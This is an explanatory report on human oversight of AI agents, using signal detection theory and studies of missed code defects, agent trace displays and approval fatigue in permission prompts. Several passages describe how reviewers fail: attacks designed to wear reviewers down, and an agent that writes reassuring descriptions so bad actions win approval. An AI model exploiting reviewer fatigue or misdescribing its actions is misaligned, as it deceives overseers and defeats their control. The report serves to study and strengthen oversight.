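When bad actions are rare and misses do a lot of harm, most of an ideal overseer's overrides are false alarms. An overseer who stopped good work in 36 of 42 overrides may have made the best possible use of the evidence, though a manager might conclude that they were careless or didn't understand the agent. An overseer with the same skill could get half of their overrides right only by raising the criterion c to about 1.9, which would let through eight of the ten bad actions. That policy would be best only if a miss were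 little more than twice as harmful as a false alarm.

Greater skill helps, but the overseer needs a lot of it. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal overseer with a d′ of 3 catches about 8 bad actions and wrongly stops about 21 good ones. The overseer's d′ must reach about 4 before slightly more than half of the overrides are right.

The choice of criterion can matter as much as skill. If each miss takes 20 minutes to repair, accepting every action would lead to 200 minutes of repairs. The ideal overseer reduces the total time lost to misses and needless stops to about 120 minutes. An equally skilled overseer who used the midpoint as the criterion would catch more bad actions, about 8, but would also stop 157 good ones and reduce the total only to about 190 minutes.

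According to Landy, when one kind of case is much rarer or one kind of mistake much more serious, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. If the overseer moved it only halfway, to 0.4, they would catch about 7 bad actions and wrongly stop about 80 good ones, for a total loss of about 135 minutes. In this example, a roughly right criterion is good enough. Landy also cites evidence that people's criterion drifts during a session, so a single value of c may be an average of several different policies.

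### Two criteria when a reviewer flags actions

The best criterion also depends on what any warning system has already reported. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes that a person working with an automated classifier should use a lower criterion when the classifier gives an alert than when it doesn't.

In the earlier example, an automated reviewer flagged 40 actions, 16 of them bad, and let through 960, four of them bad. If the overseer has a d′ of 2 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is about −1.3 for flagged actions and 1.2 for unflagged ones. The overseer should therefore stop a flagged action on very slight evidence but an unflagged one only on strong evidence. The first criterion corresponds to compliance with a flag, and the second to reliance on the absence of one.

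This calculation assumes that the overseer's evidence is independent of the reviewer's. If both react to the same suspicious word in a command, the overseer's alarm adds little information beyond the reviewer's flag, and treating it as independent evidence would lead to too many overrides.

### Applying the theory to human oversight

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that oversight of high-risk AI can't be effective unless people reliably detect errors, and that signal detection theory helps explain when they do. The paper counts both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. The theory applies easily to inaccurate outputs, such as wrong classifications, because they conflict with the facts. To apply it to unfair outputs, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness.

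Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the requirements. An agent shortlists exactly those 100 people. If fairness means treating equally qualified people alike, the shortlist is fair, and an overseer who rejects it raises a false alarm. The same rejection is a hit if fairness means shortlisting the same share of men and women. The overseer's measured sensitivity therefore depends on which definition the researcher picks. Better data would not settle which definition to use, because no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

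The 2024 paper also considers how features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity and response bias. Gaube and colleagues, a group that includes Langer and Baum, propose that overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. The cues must therefore be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Too little time, a confusing interface or poor training can each make this harder, which would mainly reduce sensitivity. The personal consequences people expect from mistakes and interventions should mainly affect response bias. For example, an employer who rewards people for accepting the AI's output quickly gives them a reason to raise their criterion.

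Some influences probably affect both sensitivity and the criterion. A deadline, for example, leaves less time to read a command, which lowers sensitivity, and makes each interruption more disruptive, which raises the criterion. So an employer who knows only that a problem comes from the task or the interface can't tell which of the two measures will change.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The results provide some evidence that what people learn before the task and how the information is presented during it both affect how well they detect errors.

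### When an action has no clear standard

The theory works best when everyone can agree afterwards that an agent's action was bad, such as deleting the wrong database. Some bad actions are much worse than others, but researchers can account for this by giving each type its own severity weight and base rate. The overseer would then use a lower criterion for commands that delete data than for edits to a web page's wording.

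Signal detection theory doesn't work for judgement calls, which are decisions with more than one defensible answer. If two ways of organising a program would both work and the developer rejects the agent's choice, there is no basis for calling the rejection a hit or a false alarm. Defining a bad action as any action the developer doesn't want would not solve this. Every override would then count as a hit unless the developer misunderstood the action or later regretted stopping it, so there would be almost no false alarms to measure.

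Even where a clear standard exists, the two curves may differ in width. An agent's bad actions could range from obvious disasters to faults that almost nobody would notice, while its good actions look much alike. Suppose the peaks are two units apart and the curve for bad actions is twice as wide. If an overseer's criterion is one unit above the peak for good actions, the standard formula gives a d′ of 1.5. If the overseer then raises the criterion by one more unit, d′ rises to 2.0 with no change in ability, so a change in readiness to intervene would look like a change in skill.

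Researchers can avoid this problem by asking overseers how confident they are that each action is bad, then calculating H and F as if each confidence level had been the criterion. Plotting H against F gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The area under it is the chance that the overseer would find a randomly chosen bad action more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Wixted notes that this measure doesn't depend on the shapes of the distributions of suspicion for good and bad actions. But it requires confidence ratings, which people approving commands at work don't normally give.

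### When one action leads to another

The standard calculations treat each action as a separate test, but an agent's actions build on one another. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and begins a series of 12 changes to the wrong database. One overseer stops it at the first change and another at the twelfth. Counting actions gives the first overseer one hit and no misses, a hit rate of 100%. The second has one hit and 11 misses, a hit rate of 8%. The other 11 changes don't appear in the first overseer's record because the early override prevented them. The first overseer did intervene sooner, but the difference in hit rates comes from a single mistake by the agent, so it is much weaker evidence than 12 separate tests would be.

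It is better to treat the agent's whole run as one item and record how soon the overseer stopped it. This also works when each command looks harmless but the sequence is wrong. However, a month's work may contain only a few dozen runs, which makes estimates of the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) less precise.

The theory can also allow for a base rate that changes during a run. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are bad, but that after one bad action the chance that the next is bad rises to 30%. If d′ is 2 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion falls from 0.8 to about −1.1 after a bad action. An ideal overseer who has just caught a mistake should therefore stop the agent again on very little evidence, even though this will also stop about half of the good actions that follow. An observer who saw only the average could mistake this change for inconsistency.

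### When the overseer chooses where to look

Participants in a typical laboratory experiment see every item, but an overseer can skip some, which makes the usual formulas misleading. Suppose the overseer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.8 reads a random half of the actions and accepts the rest unread. The overseer's intervention rates fall by half, to 29% of bad actions and 1.8% of good ones, and the formulas give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 1.3. The overseer seems less skilled and more reluctant to intervene, although they judge the actions they read exactly as before.

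Researchers can extend the theory by adding a third quantity, the chance that the overseer looks at an action at all. To estimate it, they would need at least a record of which actions the overseer opened. Models of vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention over long periods, can also allow sensitivity and the criterion to change with time. Researchers might compare how the overseer responds to seeded errors in the first and last hours of a shift, because a single average over a long test would hide any decline.

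The formula for the best criterion also ignores the time spent reading actions. In the example of 1,000 actions, when each miss loses 20 minutes, the ideal overseer saves 80 minutes compared with accepting everything. Reading each action for just five seconds would take 83 minutes, so it would be slightly better to accept everything unread. When each miss loses 200 minutes, the saving is about 1,570 minutes, and the reading is clearly worthwhile.

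A fuller model would include the earlier rule for when to check. It could also give the overseer two criteria, a low one for looking more closely and a higher one for overriding. This describes conditional reliance better than a single choice between accepting and overriding.

### When the agent writes the evidence

An agent often writes much of what its overseer reads, including the plan, the explanation of each command and the final summary. If the agent describes good and bad actions in the same reassuring way, the two curves coincide for anyone who reads only its descriptions, and d′ is zero. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate wherever the overseer puts the criterion. A more suspicious overseer would stop more actions, both good and bad, without getting better at telling them apart. To do better, the overseer needs evidence from another source, such as the changed files themselves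 or a test that the agent didn't write.

d′ therefore depends on both the overseer and what the agent shows them, so it may change when a company updates the agent. An overseer who does well on seeded errors with honest descriptions could do badly with an agent that has learned which descriptions win approval. If the agent's bad actions looked safer than its good ones, d′ would be negative. The theory could describe that failure afterwards, but d′ measured in earlier tests would not have predicted it.

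More detailed accounts can also make a reviewer too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one of the user's requirements, and the reviews available to the models always included evidence of any fault. They varied only the account of how another AI had supposedly reached the recommendation and whether each review named its restaurant. When a recommendation was faulty, the most elaborate account included a claim to have verified the broken requirement.

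These false assurances did not lead the models to accept bad recommendations. Across all five models, the hit rate was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the most detailed one. But the model that reacted most strongly went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96% as the accounts became more detailed. Adding restaurant names to the reviews greatly reduced these false alarms but did not eliminate them. Two models from Anthropic barely reacted to the accounts.

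Chen and colleagues interpret the result as a shift in criterion with no loss in the ability to detect errors. Their evidence is that in 98% of hits, the model named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. But for the model that rejected 96% of correct recommendations, the hit rate was so close to 100% that d′ is very hard to estimate. That model may also have become worse at telling good recommendations from bad. People may react differently from AI models, and they may lack the patience to read a long account closely enough to become suspicious of it. The experiment also didn't test concealment, because the reviews that exposed each fault were always available to read.

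## Sensitivity: whether overseers can tell bad agent work from good

The AI models that Chen and colleagues tested always had the evidence of a fault in front of them. A person supervising an agent usually has to find that evidence or create it by running a test. Suppose the developer moving the shop's customer records tries the agent's conversion script on ten customers, each with one address, and all ten records come out right. If the script's only fault is that it drops second addresses, a perfect script would have given the same results, so the test gives no information about the fault. Testing the script on a customer with two addresses would expose the fault, but only if the developer compares the old and new records and notices that an address is missing.

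In practice, sensitivity means having evidence that separates bad work from good, and reading that evidence correctly. An overseer can look at an agent's work for a long time and still lack that evidence or misread it.

### An experiment with silent and visible defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 programmers checked an agent's code. Each programmer did six short Python tasks for an imaginary gym, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure, in an order that varied between programmers.

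Each solution had to pass a set of automated checks before participants could submit it. Code with a silent defect passed these checks, while code with a visible failure did not, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

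They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The results varied greatly by task.

| Task | Silent defect | Test that would expose it | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starts as another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Lists each member in only one class | A member attends two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
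| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Readings arrive out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request appears further down | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge with an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

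A single well-chosen example would expose any one of these defects, but the share of participants who fixed them ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, and is not an estimate of how often developers catch an agent's mistakes at work.

### Feeling careful, acting carefully and finding the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which the researchers measured by asking them to rate their confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

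The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect, so it would have given an employer little help in deciding which work to check again. Of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%). In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't.

Self-ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing ratings by the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants who generally rated themselves high did not spend more time or run more tests than those who rated themselves low.

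Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Anyone who finds a defect then needs time to repair it, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the other defects.

Kaufman and Murali (2026) avoided this complication in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Their 86 programmers judged the correctness of AI-written assertions (lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result) but did not have to repair them. Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they recognised a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Careful checking seems to take longer, but the difference is much smaller than in the experiment that included repairs.

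Visible activity can also mislead, so a company that judges its overseers by how busy they look might reward the wrong people. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants weren't typing for about 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the two outcomes.

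### Where checking broke down

The researchers traced what participants did in all 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, participants did some checking beyond the required automated checks, so most misses did not come from a failure to look. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
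| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, a general check might be rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. Testing a cancelled charge would be more targeted, because the task required the code to handle cancellations, but it would not reveal that the code ignored refunds. A participant could find that defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, seeing that the balance was not zero, and realising why this was wrong.

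In 34 of the 43 misses, participants never had the evidence they needed. They had it but failed to understand it in only five. The other four count as misses only because the researchers required a repair. Counting them as detections would raise the overall rate from 39% to 45%.

Participants did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second round they chose better checks and interpreted the results better. They produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and recognised it in 54%, up from 31%. Chance could easily explain the increase in evidence, but not the increase in recognition.

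Between the rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues had shown participants how their first three solutions performed. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. The researchers do not report a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether such participants became better at telling good code from bad or only more suspicious of all code. Developers at work may also improve less, because they are seldom told soon afterwards what they missed.

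### Skill at the task and experience with agents

Participants who rated themselves better at Python fixed more silent defects, at a rate of 16.7% for beginners, 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents did not predict success. This makes sense if the hard part is working out what could be wrong with the code, because someone who delegates to agents every day may write good instructions and still not think to test a refund.

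However, only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. In Kaufman and Murali's larger sample, neither programming experience nor Python skill predicted how accurately participants judged assertions. Skill may matter more when people have to devise their own tests than when they judge a single line of code in an online survey. The link in the smaller experiment may also have been partly due to chance.

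Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted 73.9% of correct assertions but recognised only 49.0% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Given one correct and one incorrect assertion, someone with that sensitivity would pick out the incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 92% for the overseer with a d′ of 2 in the earlier example. The d′ of 0.6 is a rough estimate because it pools people and assertions that differed widely. For one function, 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion and only 10% recognised the incorrect one.

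These participants were no better at knowing when they were wrong. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they judged an assertion correctly.

### What happens after a visible failure

People sometimes become more careful after catching an AI in an obvious mistake. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said that discovering an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check things.

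The experiment offers some evidence that this alertness is brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that people check more closely after a visible failure, but that a single success may be enough to reassure them.

The evidence for this is weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The tasks also varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

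The size of the drop is also odd. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure made people more alert and the effect then wore off, the rate should have fallen back towards 39%, not to 9%. Perhaps a correct solution made people less careful than they had been at the start, or these six people were unusually unlucky or weak at the task. The 39% is not a clean baseline either, because half of those defects came in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first.

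The experiment therefore can't show how long people stay alert. But participants missed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, so such a failure is not enough to make people reliable.

### Showing the agent's steps in different ways

If overseers often lack the right evidence, a better display might help them find it. Many agents already show a trace, which records their steps and reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested different displays for Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

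The first study used the agent's ordinary trace, which participants found long and repetitive. In one task, they asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none worked out the correct saving.

In the second study, participants used one of three summaries to judge answers that the agent had already produced. The Flowchart summary showed the agent's main actions as a diagram. Citation gave a written explanation with links to screenshots. Specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests. The full trace was available with all three.

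| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

Specification did best with both right and wrong answers, which looks like better sensitivity and not just greater suspicion. But each display had its own three tasks, so Specification's may have been easier.

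Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out one step badly, such as reading the wrong price on the right website. Flowchart, which drew the most attention to the process, had the lowest detection rate. Yet participants also struggled when a display separated the facts from the steps that had produced them.

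The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked a specification to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each display. The share of correct judgements rose from 72.9% with the ordinary display to 77.1% with the new one, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came from two fewer false alarms.

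The new display seemed to help people catch wrong answers faster, in an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 using the ordinary trace. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. Both estimates are uncertain because the study was small, and the true effect on time could be zero.

The new display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent had apparently met, which may partly explain the extra confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong about having met it. The display made the agent's claims easier to check, but a hurried reader could think they had already been checked.

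Other experiments support showing people evidence instead of conclusions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in AI-written sentences with help from another AI. People relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. At least on the cases where the assistant was least sure, seeing only search results and quoted evidence helped people when it was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This help stopped working as people became more practised, so a display that works for beginners may need to change later.

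Explanations can also give people a false sense of understanding. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required made people less accurate than complete comments did, and more confident than they were without comments. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with the conclusion of an AI's reasoning tended to trust it more and notice fewer errors in its steps.

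### Whether people would do better with more at stake

Participants in these experiments had little to lose by missing an error. One programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that more serious work would get more checking. A developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete a live database.

Interviews with working developers partly support this objection. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, one developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how well people check important work.

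But low stakes don't easily explain the high confidence. Programmers who had knowingly skimped on checking should have been unsure of their solutions, yet in 79% of misses they were confident that the code met every requirement. Most had also done more checking than the researchers required. They seem to have believed they had checked enough, and higher stakes may not help someone who doesn't realise a test is missing. This evidence isn't decisive, since people who care little about a task may also give careless confidence ratings.

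Two studies of AI advice varied the stakes. In one, *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed a made-up disease from images of imaginary creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group could lose a £4.50 bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening, while the other could lose £1.50 and read that it was mild. With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer but was no more accurate, and it made more mistakes when the advice was wrong. However, the two groups rated the task as equally important, so the bonus and the description of the disease may not have changed how much people cared.

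Money helped somewhat more in the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice was usually wrong. In one experiment, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and could decline to answer at no cost. Among people with access to the AI, payment raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% and slightly reduced how often they asked for advice, but their average confidence hardly changed, from 75.9 to 73.5. Paid participants without access to the AI got 33% right, with an average confidence of only 37.7.

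The two studies suggest that higher stakes can increase effort without making people much better at recognising bad advice. However, neither involved supervising an agent, and stakes of a few cents or pounds are a poor substitute for responsibility for a company's data.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had real work at stake, but they also relied on weak evidence. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Others skimmed its summaries, or took agreement between two agents as a sign that both were right. One developer used an agent to build and release a feature in Go, a language the developer had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The feature worked, but someone so new to Go might have said the same about code with a serious fault.

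## Response bias: how readily overseers intervene

Response bias (the criterion c) is the threshold of evidence at which an overseer steps in. An overseer can notice that a command looks odd and still approve it if the evidence falls below that threshold.

A high threshold for intervening can be sensible when little is at stake. A developer whose agent works on a disposable copy of a website can let doubtful commands through, but doing the same with a hospital's patient records would be reckless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict for them.

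### What moves the threshold

People intervene less readily when trouble is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets in medical images, simulated baggage and simpler displays. When targets were rare rather than present about half the time, people's criterion for reporting a target rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

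The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Something similar may happen to a developer who approves a command and sees the work continue normally. Unlike the participants in these experiments, the developer may never hear about a miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that an organisation can also change how common bad cases seem, without changing how common they are, through the examples it uses to give reviewers feedback.

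The time and effort needed to interrupt the agent also affect how readily overseers intervene. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Refusing usually takes more effort than approving, since the developer may have to explain the objection and then check what the agent tries instead. Gaube and colleagues add that people interpret cues differently depending on how harmful they think an error would be and how burdensome they think intervening would be. Someone who dreads a delay may therefore see an ambiguous command as harmless.

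Work pressure can do more than raise the threshold for intervening, because a person who reads nothing has no evidence to weigh. Another developer described having three hours to deliver something and deciding to test the result and ship it without reading anything. Social pressure could also discourage overrides, for example if a junior employee hesitates to stop an agent that a manager set up, but the interviews did not test this.

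### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person is asked to approve many actions. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true share may be higher.

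Overseers' expectations may affect how readily they intervene as much as the tiredness implied by the word "fatigue". One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". A break would help a tired person but wouldn't change the expectation that the next prompt will be like the earlier ones. That expectation is usually correct, but it becomes dangerous when a harmful command looks like the harmless ones before it.

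Users have less reason to read approval prompts carefully once they have learned that the prompts reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

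*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two companies that make agents, Perplexity and Anthropic, identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

Asking people to approve more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, not an experiment on people. The earlier example of an automated reviewer shows how this could happen. If the automated reviewer flags 40 actions, 16 of them bad, and a person catches 80% of the bad ones, the person stops about 13. If it flags 190 actions, 19 of them bad, and the extra work reduces the share the person catches to 60%, the person stops only about 11.

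### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported the largest test of approval fatigue. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm because it never ran.

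The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks Claude Code's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% for commands that appeared early in a session to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Testers caught 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed and 15% of those it blocked. This suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch, so testers added little protection against the commands the reviewer missed.

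Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly. Willison accepted that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behaviour. He wanted more independent confirmation of the article's separate claim that auto mode had stopped every attack in a test using text planted by attackers.

Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks.

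Anthropic says such a high approval rate suggests many users click through reflexively, but a rate of 97% is also compatible with careful checking of a fairly reliable agent. The ideal overseer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2 and an agent that went wrong 1% of the time, approved about 96% of actions. The rules that let almost any code run are better evidence of low scrutiny, because they apply to commands the user has not yet seen.

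Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. But this rate doesn't show that they have a lower threshold for rejecting plans, because a plan gives them more to disagree with and sending one back for changes is a normal part of planning. Many of those rejections may concern judgement calls rather than errors.

### Poor detection or a high threshold

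The testers' low hit rate could mean that they couldn't recognise a dangerous command, or that they needed very strong evidence before refusing one. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the false-alarm rate, which is how often the testers refused ordinary commands. Anthropic did not report it.

The 3% rejection rate from real use can serve as a rough substitute. With a hit rate of 13.6%, it gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5, which would mean weak detection combined with a high threshold. This is only an illustration, because the 3% comes from different people who were doing their own work. It also includes any bad commands that they rightly rejected. The answer changes considerably with the assumed rate:

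| Assumed false-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If testers refused one ordinary command in 1,000, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones quite well but hardly ever acted on what they saw, so they might need a reason to speak up. If they refused one in ten, they could barely tell the two apart and would need clearer prompts or more training.

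For an overseer with a d′ of 0.8 and an agent that goes wrong once in 1,000 actions, a c of 1.5 would be the best choice if a miss did about 310 times as much harm as a needless interruption. If an interruption takes a minute, such a miss does about five hours of damage. Deleting a company's live database would usually do far more, so an overseer protecting one should use a lower threshold. For a mistake that someone could repair in ten minutes, a c of 1.5 would be too low.

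### Why blocking fell during the session

The fall from 17% to 5% has several possible explanations too. Testers might have demanded more evidence, stopped reading many of the prompts, or become worse at recognising danger in the prompts they read. Each would have a different effect on how often they refused ordinary commands. If that rate started at 3%, it would change roughly as follows:

| What changed | Refusals of ordinary commands |
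|---|---|
| Testers needed more evidence | Fall to 0.5% |
| Testers left about 70% of prompts unread | Fall to 0.9% |
| Testers could no longer tell dangerous commands from safe ones | Rise to 8% |

In the last case, testers would still block 8% of dangerous commands, so under these assumptions a loss of sensitivity alone could not explain a fall to 5%. But a different starting rate could change that conclusion.

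Researchers who study vigilance have faced the same difficulty for decades. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that if false alarms are already close to zero, they have no room to fall, so a rising threshold looks the same as declining sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe two studies from 1963 that reached conflicting conclusions about which change was responsible. They add that people who stop paying attention can look like a mixture of both, as did the overseer in the earlier example who read only half of the actions.

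Klein and Feltmate also report that in the first laboratory studies, in the 1940s, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in detection, but urging people to pay attention did not. Permission prompts may work differently because a developer has to click to approve a dangerous command, whereas a person watching a display can miss a signal by doing nothing.

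In Anthropic's comparison, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the testers who saw it early were different people from those who saw it late. If people who approved prompts quickly also got through more of them, they would be overrepresented in the late group, and some of the apparent fatigue could be a difference between people. Randomly assigning the dangerous command's position would help, but only if everyone reached their assigned prompt.

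### Testers with nothing of their own to lose

The testers had no code of their own at risk. A command that would be disastrous on a company's server might do little harm in an environment built for a study, so a tester could reasonably have approved it. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

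The low hit rate may therefore underestimate how often developers would protect their own work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve clearly dangerous commands in large numbers, but only a rough guide to how often they do so when their own data is at stake.

People did much better in another simulation where they also had nothing to lose. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

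One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. The resulting hit and false-alarm rates give an estimated d′ of about 1.8 and c of about 0.7. These participants had only 18 decisions to make and saw plain descriptions of each action, and more than a third of the actions they saw went beyond the task. These differences could help explain why they blocked so much more than Anthropic's testers.

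The estimate also depends on what counts as a bad action. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to, perhaps because most of them found the call helpful. Leaving that action out raises the hit rate to about 68%.

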